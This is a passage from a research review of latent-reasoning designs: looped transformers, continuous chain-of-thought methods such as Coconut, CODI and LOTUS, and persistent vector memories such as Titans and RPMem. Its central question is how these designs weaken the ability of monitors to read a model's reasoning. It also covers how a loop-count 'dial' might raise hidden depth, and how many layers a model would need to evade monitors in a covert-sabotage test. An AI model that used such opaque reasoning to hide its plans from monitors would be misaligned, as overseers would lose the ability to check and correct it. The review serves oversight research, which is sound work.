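with $\lambda=0.5$. They found a second problem in mixture-of-experts models, which is that the model kept choosing the same experts on every loop, so the later loops had little new to contribute. Giving each loop its own mechanism for choosing experts helped.

With these changes, He and colleagues trained small models with nine to twelve loops. With total computation held roughly equal, a 700-million-parameter model did best with five loops. Perplexity fell from 18.36 without loops to 16.54, although average accuracy on other tests rose by less than a percentage point. This is the best evidence so far that two loops isn't a natural limit, but nobody has shown the same for a model anywhere near the size of Loopie, let alone a leading commercial one.

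### Thirty-two layers twice, or sixty-four once

*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* credits a commentator called thebes with the argument that only a looped model's total depth matters for monitoring. The post agrees that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model. It tentatively suggests that the looped model is slightly easier to monitor, because reusing the same weights limits what it can compute.

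This is right about depth, because the looped model and the ordinary 64-layer model do the same number of operations between one written token and the next. An overseer who accepts the ordinary model therefore has no reason to object to the loop itself.

But evidence suggests that, at equal depth, models that repeat their layers reason better without text than models whose layers are all different. Saunshi and colleagues found that 12 layers run twice beat 24 different layers on maths word problems and on the reasoning primitives. Zhu and colleagues tested small models on nested arithmetic that they had to answer with no written steps. On the hardest version, a model with three layers run four times got 92.2% right, compared with 34.8% for a model with 12 different layers.

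The Bizet example suggests why. An ordinary model must store facts in several layers to guarantee that the second fact is available in a later layer, while a model that repeats its whole stack can use all its layers again. Limited weights may restrict how many facts a looped model can store without restricting how well it can combine them. The models tested were small, and nobody has run an equivalent test of monitoring. Still, a developer who reports that a looped model is no deeper than an ordinary one hasn't shown that it needs to write down as much of its reasoning.

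Looping may also give overseers more to read. Zhu and colleagues trained Ouro to predict the next token after every loop, so an observer can see its provisional answer each time. They asked it whether pairs of questions from Quora meant the same thing, and its answers after two loops matched its answers after four only 36% of the time. They interpret this as a sign that the loops help determine the answer and don't just justify a decision the model has already made. That seems fair, but it also means the early answer is a poor guide to the final one, and a provisional answer doesn't explain how the model reached it.

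### Turning up the dial

Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in the same post, takes the more worrying view. He compares the loop count to a "dial" that a company could set low today and turn up when competitors catch up. An ordinary model has no such setting. The post's author adds in a comment that a company could do all its expensive training with few loops, then hope the model works with more loops after little or no fine-tuning. On this view, someone is much more likely to reach a hidden depth of 10,000 operations by looping than by adding new layers.

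Zhu and colleagues trained Ouro with four loops, then ran it with one to eight. The table shows, in percent, the smaller base model's accuracy on MMLU and the larger model's accuracy on olympiad problems after training on written reasoning.

| Loops | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 41.2 | 60.4 | 66.7 | 67.5 | 66.6 | 65.8 | 65.3 | 64.5 |
| Olympiad problems | 19.0 | 68.6 | 75.6 | 76.4 | 71.9 | 69.2 | 57.6 | 39.3 |

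Both models get worse past four loops, and the reasoning model loses almost half its accuracy by the eighth. Huginn works with a wide range of loop counts because it was trained on a wide range, but its gains level off. On a set of easy science questions, it scored 65.1% with eight loops, 69.5% with 16 and 69.9% with 32. *LoopFormer* (2026) likewise trains one model to work with different numbers of loops, up to the maximum used in training. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformters via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) shows that going beyond the training range can be unreliable. Some looped models trained on binary addition handled much longer numbers than those in training, while others failed on numbers only slightly longer, although the training runs differed only in random details.

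Repeating layers can also slightly improve ordinary models. In *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated layers in finished models without retraining them. Simply running a block again usually made the model worse. Taking several smaller steps through four middle layers gave modest gains, such as 2.6 percentage points on a harder version of MMLU for one Qwen model. Applying a similar method to all 28 layers of another model lowered its average score by 28 points.

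So nobody can get much extra reasoning out of a model just by raising the number of loops, unless its developer has already trained it to use more. That narrows Greenblatt's concern to two cases. A company might train a model with many loops and release it with few, in which case raising the number would work immediately. Or it might train with few and add more later, and how much training that would take is an open question. Nanbeige's developers found that starting with loops worked better than adding them to a finished model, which suggests that late conversion sacrifices some performance. Researchers are also working to make loops easier to add. *Loop-μP* (2026) gives a method for scaling up the number of loops alongside a model's width and depth.

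*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites experiments on open-weight models in which models with 1.3 times as many layers had twice the no-CoT time horizon. At that rate, doubling the layers would multiply the horizon by about six. According to the post, the figure is uncertain, and a loop would probably add less than a new set of layers. The post also cites an estimate by Joey Yudelson that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to become twice as good at evading monitors in SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage. If each loop counted as a full set of new layers, going from two loops to four would fall well short of that increase, but going from two to 16 would be enough.

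### Signs of a loop

Anyone with a model's code and weights can check whether the program runs the same layers more than once for a token. Without the code, one can compare the number of arithmetic operations per token with the number of active parameters. An ordinary model does about two operations per token for each active parameter, and a model that runs all its layers $r$ times does about $2r$.

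Speed is a weaker clue. Each loop has to wait for the previous one, so looping increases the time a model takes to produce a token. But extra layers do too, and running 32 layers twice should take about as long as running 64 layers once. Faster chips or a less busy server could also offset the time that loops add.

Variation in speed would be stronger evidence, because a model that adjusts the number of loops for each token should take longer on harder ones. With automatic stopping, Huginn used on average 3.5 more loops on questions about moral scenarios than on high school maths. A model with a fixed number of loops wouldn't show this pattern, and Raschka points out that even Ouro's released code runs every loop before selecting which result to use.

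The most useful measurement is accuracy at each number of loops, which only the developer can provide for a closed model. A model that depends on looping does very badly with one loop (Huginn got none of the GSM8K problems right), improves quickly over the next few, and then levels off or declines. To measure latent reasoning in particular, the developer would use questions that the model has to answer immediately, such as the two-hop questions about invented people. If accuracy on those is still rising at the number of loops used in the product, adding more loops could improve the model's latent reasoning further.

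## Feeding vectors back in place of words

A looped transformer has to produce a token once it finishes its loops. Vector feedback, also called continuous chain of thought, removes that requirement. The model uses the output vector of its last layer as its next input, where an ordinary model would use the token it had just produced. It can repeat this many times before it writes anything.

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known version, Coconut, in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. They argued that a model uses nearly the same computation on each word in a chain of thought, even though most words only make the sentences fluent and a few require hard planning.

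Let $F$ be the model's layers, which turn a sequence of inputs into the top vector at the latest position. Let $e(x)$ be the embedding of token $x$, and $W$ the matrix that scores the vocabulary. An ordinary model picks a word and then reads back its embedding $e(x_{n+1})$:

$$x_{n+1}\sim\operatorname{softmax}\big(W\,F(e(x_1),\dots,e(x_n))\big)$$

With vector feedback, the model skips the scoring and the lookup for $K$ steps and appends the vector itself:

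$$z_k=F\big(e(x_1),\dots,e(x_n),z_1,\dots,z_{k-1}\big),\qquad k=1,\dots,K$$

A special marker then returns the model to ordinary writing, and the model answers from the question and the $K$ vectors. Each vector has its own position, so later steps can attend to it as they would to a word. Hao and colleagues fixed $K$ in advance, but a small classifier that chose when to stop worked about as well.

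With vector feedback, the four-layer model would no longer have to write "Bizet". Layer 3 identifies the composer of *Carmen*, the top vector carries that answer back to layer 1, layer 2 supplies the birth year, and the transcript contains only "1838". But layer 2 learned to look up Bizet from the embedding of his written name, and the top vector may represent him quite differently. Balesni and colleagues suspected that the same mismatch explained why their models failed to combine invented facts. An already trained model therefore can't simply switch to vector feedback, and most of the research is about how to train models to use it.

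### Replacing written steps one at a time

Coconut starts with a model that writes out its reasoning, then replaces the written steps with vectors in stages. Stage $k$ replaces the first $k$ steps with $k\times c$ vectors, where $c$ is the number of vectors per step. For school maths problems, Hao and colleagues used two vectors per step and ended with six vectors and no written reasoning. Training counts errors only on the remaining text, so a vector doesn't have to mean the same as the step it replaced, as long as it helps the model predict that text.

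They tested this on GPT-2, using GSM8K for maths and ProsQA, a new test, for logic. Each ProsQA question lists rules of the form "every yumpus is a rempus" and asks which of two categories an individual belongs to. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Immediate answer | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4 | 76.1 |
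| Stages, with blank tokens in place of vectors | 24.1 | 96.6 |
| Stages, with nothing in place of the steps | 21.6 | 95.5 |

The vectors helped on maths, where Coconut scored twice as high as a model that answered immediately, though still lower than one that wrote out its reasoning. Coconut learned nothing useful without the training stages, so it depended on human-readable reasoning to learn from. On ProsQA, where its result looks more impressive, a model that went through the same stages without vectors came within two points of it.

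Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, replaced the stages with a single round of training. One model learns two tasks together. As the "teacher" it writes out its reasoning before the answer, and as the "student" it produces six vectors before the answer. Training then pulls the student's activations towards the teacher's at a single token, the colon in "The answer is:", which comes just before the result. If $h^l$ is the activation there at layer $l$ of $M$, the penalty is

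$$\mathcal L_{\text{KD}}=\frac1M\sum_{l=1}^{M}\big|h^l_{\text{teacher}}-h^l_{\text{student}}\big|$$

and training adjusts only the student's side of it. The idea is that the teacher's colon has attended to all the written steps, so a student that matches it must have got the same information from its vectors. Shen and colleagues also had to delete the last written step from the teacher's text. Otherwise the colon could copy the result from that step, and the student's accuracy fell from 43.7% to 31.7%.

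CODI was the first method of this kind to match written reasoning on GSM8K. With GPT-2, it scored 43.7%, compared with 44.1% for written reasoning. With the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, it scored 55.6%, compared with 61.6%, but took 0.27 seconds per problem instead of 0.73.

Coconut and CODI compute their vectors one after another, with a full forward pass for each. They are faster because six vectors replace about 25 tokens. *The Latent Space*, a survey by Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), lists one-word-at-a-time generation among the inefficiencies that vectors avoid, but this is only partly true of these two models.

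### Several routes in one vector

Hao and colleagues also claimed that a vector might hold several candidates for the next step and leave the choice until later, whereas a model writing in words has to choose one right away. They tested this by making Coconut switch back to text early. In one ProsQA problem, Alex belonged to four categories. After one vector, the model gave "lempus" the highest probability, 0.33. After two, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which it could reach only through a different category, "grimpus". Hao and colleagues compared this to breadth-first search, which follows all branches one step at a time.

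*Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) shows that this is possible in principle. The task is to decide whether a chain of links connects two points in a network of $n$ points, where no shortest route is longer than $D$ links. A two-layer transformer can solve it with $D$ vectors, because each vector holds many partial routes and each step extends them all. When a fixed-depth transformer writes out its reasoning instead, the best known method takes a number of steps that grows with $n^2$. For 100 points and routes of at most six links, the vector method needs six vectors, while the written method needs roughly 10,000 words. The paper does not rule out a shorter written method. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) studies how training could produce such vectors on the same task.

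The theorem establishes that suitable weights exist. It doesn't establish that Coconut found them, and later experiments cast doubt on that.

### Why training is slow

As *AI 2027* pointed out, vector feedback stops a model from training on a whole text at once, because each vector depends on the one before it. Coconut needs $n+1$ passes in a row to train with $n$ vectors, so the six vectors it uses on GSM8K require seven passes. A reasoning model that used vectors in place of thousands of words would need thousands of passes in a row.

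Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) argue in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* that this drawback is partly unavoidable. A model that updates a state indefinitely by an arbitrary rule must finish each update before it starts the next, so it can't be trained on all positions at once.

Learning is also harder. In written reasoning, every word has a correct answer to compare it with. In Coconut's last stage, the only errors come from the final answer, and training has to trace them back through each vector in turn. If $\theta$ stands for the weights, the effect of a change in the weights on the vector $h_t$ is

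$$\frac{dh_t}{d\theta}=\sum_{s=1}^{t}\left(\prod_{j=s+1}^{t}\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial h_{j-1}}\right)\frac{\partial h_s}{\partial\theta}$$

The product in brackets causes the trouble. If each step passes on 80% of the signal, 26% remains after six steps and almost none after a hundred. If each step instead amplifies the signal by 20%, a hundred steps multiply it by more than 80 million. Shen and colleagues list this as a limitation of CODI, where the first vector is at least six steps from the nearest error. They found that accuracy peaked at six vectors. *SIM-CoT* (2025) reports that Coconut's training collapses at eight or 16 vectors, and stabilizes it by also training each vector to predict the written step it stands for.

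*AI 2027* expected this drawback to matter less in reinforcement learning, where a model generates its output one step at a time anyway. But developers then usually update the model on the finished text in parallel, and Wang and colleagues point out that vectors interfere with this because, once the weights have changed, the stored vectors are no longer the ones the model would produce. A developer can reuse them as fixed inputs, which introduces a bias and stops training from improving them, or recompute them one after another, which is slow. Wang and colleagues suggest an approximation that needs only a few parallel passes, but they haven't tried it in reinforcement learning.

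### Larger models and longer reasoning

*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) compared these methods on GSM8K at three model sizes, which made it clearer how well they work beyond GPT-2. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | GPT-2, 124 million | Llama, 1 billion | Llama, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.7 | 58.4 | 71.5 |
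| Immediate answer | 19.1 | 28.8 | 38.3 |
| CODI | 42.0 | 52.7 | 60.8 |
| CODI with SIM-CoT | 42.6 | 56.1 | 62.3 |
| LOTUS | 44.1 | 57.3 | 70.0 |

CODI scores less than one point below written reasoning in the smallest model and more than ten points below it in the largest. Larger models benefit more from written reasoning than from CODI's six vectors.

LOTUS, proposed by Fan and colleagues, nearly closes the gap by combining vector feedback with looping. It puts 150 blank positions after the question, in six blocks of 25, and computes vectors for all of them at once. It then adds these vectors to the inputs and runs the same layers again, for six loops. The number of passes depends on the number of loops rather than the number of vectors, so this "thinking" takes 133 milliseconds, compared with 339 for written reasoning. Training compares each of the 150 final vectors with the word that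 would be in the same position in a written solution. Without this comparison, accuracy drops from 70.0% to 63.3%.

GSM8K is an easy test for all these methods, because its solutions are short. In *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models: A Tale of Two Regimes*, Yerram, He and Choi (2026) lengthened the reasoning step by step and compared CODI with their own method, C-MTP. C-MTP averages the embeddings of every two words of a written solution and learns to predict the words in each pair. It can train on a whole text in parallel, and each training step takes about half as long as CODI's. The table shows results for the one-billion-parameter Llama model, with each method's best setting.

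| Problems and style of reasoning | Tokens of written reasoning | Written | CODI | C-MTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, equations only | 27 | 61.9 | 53.0 | 53.3 |
| GSM8K, full sentences | 70 | 53.7 | 47.8 | 43.5 |
| GSM8K, the model's own explanations | 174 | 44.0 | 28.4 | 35.2 |
| MATH, harder high school problems | 350 | 23.8 | 9.9 | 7.4 |

On MATH, both methods lose more than half the accuracy of written reasoning. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters lost even more, scoring about 14% with either method and 53% with written reasoning. Giving CODI 20 vectors instead of 10 made it slightly less accurate on MATH in both models, so having too few vectors can't fully explain the loss.

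Fan and colleagues also tested LOTUS on solutions in full sentences, where it scored 68.1% against 68.4% for written reasoning. But its six blocks suit GSM8K, where 99% of solutions have at most six steps, and MATH solutions are often longer. So far, vectors have replaced written reasoning best when that reasoning was short. All of these experiments retrained small models that had already been trained, and a company that trained a large model to reason in vectors from the start might do better.

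### Keeping the word and adding the vector

The full-bandwidth transformer of Wang and colleagues comes closer to that. The model still writes a token at every step, but its next input blends that token with the previous top vector:

$$u_t=W^H h_{t-1}\odot\sigma(W^G e_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is the token's embedding, $W^H$ and $W^G$ are learned matrices, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $\sigma$ maps each number to between zero and one. The vector supplies the content, and the token controls how much of each entry gets through. This adds less than 1% to the computation per token.

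To train the model in parallel, Wang and colleagues run it over the whole text several times. After an ordinary first pass, they shift every top vector one position to the right, blend it with the token there, and run all positions again. After $k$ passes, information has moved $k-1$ tokens along the feedback path. A model trained with at most two passes broke down when the feedback ran for longer, but using three passes in 3% of the batches made the model stable over hundreds of tokens. The first 75% of training is ordinary, so a developer could add feedback to an ordinary model late in its training.

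They trained models with a billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. The extra passes raised the feedback model's training computation to the equivalent of 600 billion tokens. The table shows results, in percent, after further training to follow instructions.

| Test | Feedback model, feedback off | Feedback model, feedback on | Ordinary model, 400 billion tokens | Ordinary model, 1 trillion tokens |
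|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.1 | 70.7 | 68.4 | 70.1 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4 | 49.0 | 46.4 | 47.4 |
| HumanEval (code) | 45.7 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 50.0 |
| MBPP (code) | 40.2 | 41.4 | 40.3 | 41.9 |

Feedback produces modest but consistent gains when added to written reasoning. Before the instruction training, the model often reasoned in fewer words with feedback on. This effect weakened afterwards, which Wang and colleagues attribute to training examples that spell out every step.

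They say feedback adds no depth in the usual sense, because an ordinary model's computation also gets longer with every token. But it does change *opaque* depth, because an unbroken path of vectors now runs alongside the words. The limit on opaque depth, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure it, therefore grows with the length of the text.

One of their experiments suggests that the model hardly uses this extra depth. They tried to recompute the model's KV cache from the text alone for four maths solutions, which averaged about 420 tokens. After three parallel passes, the most likely next word matched the original at 99.88% of positions. Vectors that had been through hundreds of steps therefore gave nearly the same words as vectors that had been through two. This isn't surprising, because training covered only two steps of feedback. Training over more steps might teach the model to use longer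 chains.

### Removing, stopping and swapping

If the vectors do the reasoning, interfering with them should change the answers. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave Coconut-style training to four models with seven or eight billion parameters. On MMLU, they replaced the reasoning for one question with the reasoning from another. Qwen 2.5's accuracy fell from 75% to 37% when they swapped written reasoning, but only from 71% to 70% when they swapped Coconut's vectors. The other three models showed the same pattern, and at most 23% of the Coconut answers changed, compared with 53% to 75% of the answers that followed written reasoning.

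They also nudged activations to make the models comply with harmful requests. In Llama 3, this worked 50% of the time on written reasoning and 5% of the time on vectors, but in Qwen the rates were 12% and 10%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the vectors are placeholders and that the models answer without them.

That conclusion may depend on the test. Many MMLU questions test factual recall, and a model that can recall the fact doesn't need the vectors. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) compared different kinds of task by cutting the latent reasoning short after zero to five of the six vectors and making the model answer. On ProsQA and a similar logic test, Coconut and CODI almost always gave the same answer with no vectors as with all six, while models that wrote their reasoning needed 47% to 98% of their steps. This is evidence against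 the claim that the models perform a breadth-first search in the vectors. On GSM8K, Coconut and CODI did need at least some of the vectors.

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) found the same split when they removed all the vectors from models based on GPT-2. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | ProsQA | ProsQA, vectors removed | GSM8K | GSM8K, vectors removed |
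|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Blank tokens, same stages | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut with mixed-up stages | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |

On maths, Coconut clearly relies on its vectors. But the 7.7% it scores without them is less than half of what GPT-2 scores when trained to answer immediately, so part of the drop probably comes from testing the model in a situation it wasn't trained for. The last row supports this. That model went through the training stages out of order and did better without vectors, perhaps because it still tended to write its steps out.

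Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran a test that avoids this problem. They trained each model to answer immediately, after producing vectors, and after written reasoning. On GSM8K, vectors beat immediate answers by more than a point in only one of four models, while written reasoning beat vectors in all four, by between 3.5 and 29 points. So a model can come to rely on its vectors for work it could have done without them if it had been trained differently.

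Aswal and colleagues conclude that the vectors' influence is a matter of degree, so they can't simply be classed as "used" or "unused". They ran a model on one question, copied its vectors into a run on another, and measured how far the output shifted towards the first question's answer. In maths, copying all of Coconut's or CODI's vectors shifted the output more than copying the prompt's activations did. On ProsQA, it had almost no effect, though strongly amplifying the most sensitive part of Coconut's vectors changed more answers than amplifying random directions. This shows that the vectors *can* steer the model, but an effect that appears only under heavy amplification is poor evidence that they normally do.

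### Reading the vectors as numbers

The logit lens is the simplest way to read a fed-back vector. It scores the vector against the vocabulary. Dilgren and Wiegreffe give an example in which Carmen solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The top-scoring words for three of Coconut's vectors are 30, 40 and 70, which are the minutes she spends on crosswords, on sudokus and in total.

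For each problem, they searched the top ten words of every vector for a complete correct solution, allowing numbers from the question to fill the gaps. Depending on the model, they found such a solution for 65% to 93% of the problems it got right and 24% to 36% of those it got wrong. Solutions to unrelated problems turned up at most 8% of the time, so the matches aren't just luck.

Their next test worked without a known solution. They guessed a step from the top number in a vector, changed a number in the question, and checked whether the vector changed to match. For example, changing the question so that Carmen solves four crosswords should turn 30 into 40. For Coconut on GPT-2, they could verify a full chain of steps in 93% of correct answers if only one of three such changes had to work, and in 67% if all three did. The share was up to 49 percentage points lower for Coconut on the larger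 Llama model.

Aswal and colleagues dispute what such patterns show. A model with blank tokens and no feedback produced the correct intermediate numbers more often than CODI and also reproduced the apparent breadth-first search. So a readable pattern doesn't show that feedback produced it or that the model uses it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe accept the second point and present their chains as plausible hypotheses. Both results can hold because the vectors in a maths problem often do contain intermediate results, but an ordinary transformer can also compute 30 and 40 in its activations.

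Shen and colleagues decoded CODI's vectors into lists of intermediate results, then trained GPT-2 to write such lists before answering. The resulting model scored 34.0%, compared with 43.7% for CODI, which suggests that the decoding lost some of what made the vectors useful.

The readability may also come from the training. Coconut, CODI and LOTUS all learned from written solutions, and LOTUS learned to match them word for word. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the same tools may fail on a model that develops its latent reasoning with less guidance from text.

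### Steps that leave no text

The two signs of vector feedback are that the model runs full forward passes without emitting tokens and that its first layer receives vectors that don't match any entry in the vocabulary. Anyone who can run the code can look for these vectors by comparing each input with the embedding table. They then need to confirm that the vectors came from the model's own last layer, because images also enter a model as vectors outside the vocabulary.

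When a model feeds vectors back before answering, the only outside sign is a pause before the first word. With CODI, GPT-2 took 0.062 seconds per problem, compared with 0.035 when it answered immediately. Hidden text, extra loops or a busy server could cause the same delay. The full-bandwidth transformer emits a token on every pass, so it doesn't pause and its transcript looks normal. An observer has to inspect its inputs to detect the feedback.

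Feeding vectors back weakens oversight more than latent reasoning in an ordinary model does, because an ordinary model still writes out some steps of a long plan, which a monitor can read. If a model does the whole plan in fed-back vectors, the monitor sees only the question and the final answer. Korbak and colleagues' argument that long plans have to pass through text no longer holds for such a model.

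A developer can recover the vectors, even if they can't tell what the vectors mean. CODI computes them without random choices, so rerunning the same weights on the same prompt reproduces them, and an investigator can then apply probes or decoders to them. An outside auditor who receives only transcripts can't do this and has no record of the latent steps to examine.

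## Vector memory that lasts from one episode to the next

With vector feedback, hidden reasoning stops when the episode ends, because the system discards the vectors with the rest of the context. Persistent vector memory lets that reasoning continue into later episodes. A system has this kind of memory if it writes vectors during one episode and keeps them after that episode ends, and the model reads them in a later one.

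### Other ways to carry information forward

Several familiar techniques also let a model use old information. The table compares them, and its last column is about a reader who has only the transcript of the episode in which the model uses it.

| What carries the information | Form | Lasts beyond the episode | Readable in that transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | text, with its KV cache | no | yes |
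| Notes and retrieved documents | text | yes | yes |
| Saved prompt cache | vectors | yes | yes |
| Weight updates | weights | yes | no |
| Persistent vector memory | vectors | yes | no |

A model with a long context can look back at text it read hours earlier, but it is still in the same episode and the text is still in its context.

Notes outlast an episode, and the software that manages them often stores vectors too. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) describes LangMem, a memory toolkit that turns each note and the current question into vectors. LangMem picks the five notes whose vectors are most similar to the question's and adds their text to the prompt. The model reads only the text, so LangMem doesn't meet the third condition.

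Weight updates are a different kind of persistence. If a developer trains a model on last month's transcripts, the model can use what it learned without any text in its context. But training spreads what it learned across weights that every user shares, so nobody can remove it by deleting a file. Sheffield and colleagues leave such training out of opaque serial depth because they consider it separate from the model's reasoning, but they count weight changes a system makes while working on a task. The forum post *Features that current AIs don’t have that future AIs will have* lists weight updates during deployment separately from "neuralese", its term for passing activation vectors instead of English words. Some systems fall in between because they train a small, removable set of extra weights on one agent's experience.

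The saved prompt cache is the hardest case because it meets all three conditions. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026), a survey of agent memory, counts a KV cache as persistent latent memory if a system deliberately keeps and reuses it. Yet, as with DeepSeek-V4's saved cache, an overseer who has the text loses no information. So an overseer also needs to ask whether the text now in the model's context is enough to rebuild a stored vector.

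With a small change to its software, a server could process a confidential memo followed by a one-line summary, then keep only the summary's keys and values. Above the first layer, those vectors also depend on the memo, because attention has mixed information from it into them. They would differ from vectors computed from the summary alone, and might contain facts that the summary leaves out.

Ordinary prompt caches are also unreliable as memory across sessions because servers delete old entries to make room for new ones, according to *Agent Memory* (2026), a study of the computing load of long-running agents.

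### How agents remember in 2026

Deployed agents mostly remember by writing notes. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of memory poisoning, says that ChatGPT saves a memory by calling a tool, while Mem0, a memory service for agents, has a separate program watch the conversation. Mem0 condenses what was said into snippets of text and adds the relevant ones to later prompts. Agents can also merge, link and rewrite their notes from one session to the next. Sheffield and colleagues describe current models' memories as text and "opaque memory banks" as something future models might have.

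One feature of OpenAI's developer interface could be an exception. When a conversation gets too long, a process called compaction replaces much of it with a shorter item, which the developer passes to the next call. The old context is gone by then, so the item crosses from one episode to another. OpenAI's guide to the feature, *Compaction*, says the item carries forward "key prior state and reasoning", and OpenAI describes it as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". Documentation quoted in a developer forum thread, *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, says it "preserves the model's latent understanding".

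These phrases could describe vectors, but they would also fit an ordinary written summary that OpenAI encrypts so that customers can't read the model's reasoning. ExOpenAI, an unofficial programming library, labels the content a "compaction summary", which is weak evidence for text. It also gives a maximum length of 10,485,760 characters, or about 7.9 million bytes if the characters encode binary data in the usual way. By Li and colleagues' estimate for an 80-layer model, that is enough for the KV cache of only 23 tokens, but it could hold about 550 vectors the size of DeepSeek-V4's. The limit rules out a saved cache of the whole conversation but not a few hundred vectors, and only OpenAI can confirm whether the content is text or vectors.

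Apart from this one unclear case, nobody has shown that a widely used agent keeps memories in vectors that have no text source. The designs that could do this are research prototypes.

### Memory tokens

The Recurrent Memory Transformer, which Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev introduced in 2022, is the simplest of these prototypes. It splits a long text into segments and adds a few extra positions to each one. When the model finishes a segment, its final-layer vectors at those positions become extra inputs to the next segment, where the model can attend to them as it does to words. Because the final layer's output is fed back into the first layer, this is also a form of architectural recurrence.

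*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) compares its own design with the Recurrent Memory Transformer on BABILong, a test that scatters facts through very long documents and asks the model to reason across them. The Recurrent Memory Transformer did worse, which the paper attributes mainly to its small memory of 16 vectors. A program could save those vectors to disk and load them a week later, but because the test used a single long input, it doesn't show whether they would still be useful in a new conversation.

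### A memory that learns while the model runs

In Titans, the memory is a small neural network $\mathcal M$ inside the larger model, and the system trains it while the model reads. For each token, the model computes a key $k$ and a value $v$, much as in attention. The memory should return $v$ when it receives $k$, so its error is

$$\ell=\lVert \mathcal M(k)-v\rVert^2$$

Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient of this error, the direction and size of the correction it calls for, the token's "surprise". A token that the memory already predicts well causes almost no change. The full update also has momentum $S$, which lets a surprising token affect how strongly the memory stores the tokens after it, and a forgetting rate $\alpha$:

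$$S_t=\eta_t S_{t-1}-\theta_t\nabla\ell,\qquad \mathcal M_t=(1-\alpha_t)\mathcal M_{t-1}+S_t$$

Suppose the whole memory is one number $m$, which starts at zero and multiplies the key. The key is 1 and the value to remember is 4. The gradient of $(m-4)^2$ is $-8$, so with $\theta=0.25$ and no momentum or forgetting, $m$ rises to 2. If the same pair comes up again, the gradient is only $-4$, and $m$ rises to 3. To read the memory, the model passes a query through the network without updating it.

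Behrouz and colleagues trained models with up to 760 million parameters on texts of 4,000 tokens, then hid an item in 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The version that feeds the memory's output into attention found the item in 95% to 98% of cases, depending on the kind of item. Mamba2, a recurrent model with no such memory module, found it in at most 5%. When the memory module could not forget, its accuracy on long inputs fell from 93% to 86%.

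All of this also took place within single inputs. *METTA* (2026) explains that in test-time training, a closely related design, the memory's parameters reset with each sequence. Such a memory therefore persists only if the surrounding software saves it. *Nested Learning* (2025) describes Hope, a successor to Titans that adds blocks that update at different rates, so that the slower ones can keep knowledge for longer.

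Some evidence suggests that the approach works less well when the rest of the model can't adapt. In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) built their own version because the original code wasn't public, and the memory helped in their tests too. But when they froze the rest of a trained model and let only the memory learn from news articles, 50 rounds of updates changed the model's scores by less than a thousandth, and further updates slowly lowered them. They suspect that the frozen layers kept producing keys and values that no longer suited the changed memory. Their models were tiny and predicted fewer than 6% of hidden words correctly, so this is weak evidence about large ones. Still, a company that added a lasting memory to a finished model would also be combining fixed weights with a memory that keeps changing.

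### Memory compiled from text

In a method called Cartridges, a developer trains a short set of key and value vectors to stand in for a long document, until the model answers questions much as it would with the document in its context. The model can then read these vectors through ordinary attention in any number of later episodes. The vectors come from training on a document the developer chose, so they don't record anything the model did in an earlier episode. An overseer can read the document but can't check exactly what information from it the vectors contain.

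Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RPMem*, apply a similar idea to an agent's own history, and they test it across as many as 64 sessions. After each session, a frozen language model reads the text, and a small trained network compresses its activations into a block of vectors $q_t$ of fixed size. A gate then merges this block with the accumulated memory $h$:

$$z_t=\sigma\big([h_{t-1};q_t]W+b\big),\qquad h_t=z_t\odot h_{t-1}+(1-z_t)\odot q_t$$

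Each entry of $z_t$ lies between zero and one and sets how much of the old value to keep. When the user asks something, a decoder turns the memory into small matrices that the system adds to the serving model's frozen weights. The user's history takes up no space in the prompt, and removing the matrices restores the original model.

On PERMA, which tests whether an agent keeps up with a user's changing preferences, RPMem scored 85.5%. The same model scored 72.5% with the entire history in its context, and Metis, another vector memory, scored 80.2%. Results on a second benchmark were more mixed. Ten turns after a user stated a preference, LightMem, a text-based system, scored 81.3% and RPMem scored 69.8%. After 300 turns, RPMem was slightly ahead, with 74.8% against 73.5%. Yu and colleagues credit vector memory in general with "superior fidelity", but these results support that only for some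 tasks. RPMem also benefited from a gate trained for each benchmark. A gate trained on PERMA scored 38% on another test, compared with 46% for a gate trained on that test.

RPMem meets all three conditions for persistent vector memory, but it leaves little room for hidden reasoning. Its memory comes only from the text of past sessions, so someone with all the transcripts and the frozen networks could recompute it. The old memory also feeds into the new one through a single gate rather than through the layers of a language model. A system that let the model read its old vectors, reason from them and save the resulting activations would be more worrying, because its hidden computation could grow without limit, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out.

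### Learning what will be useful later

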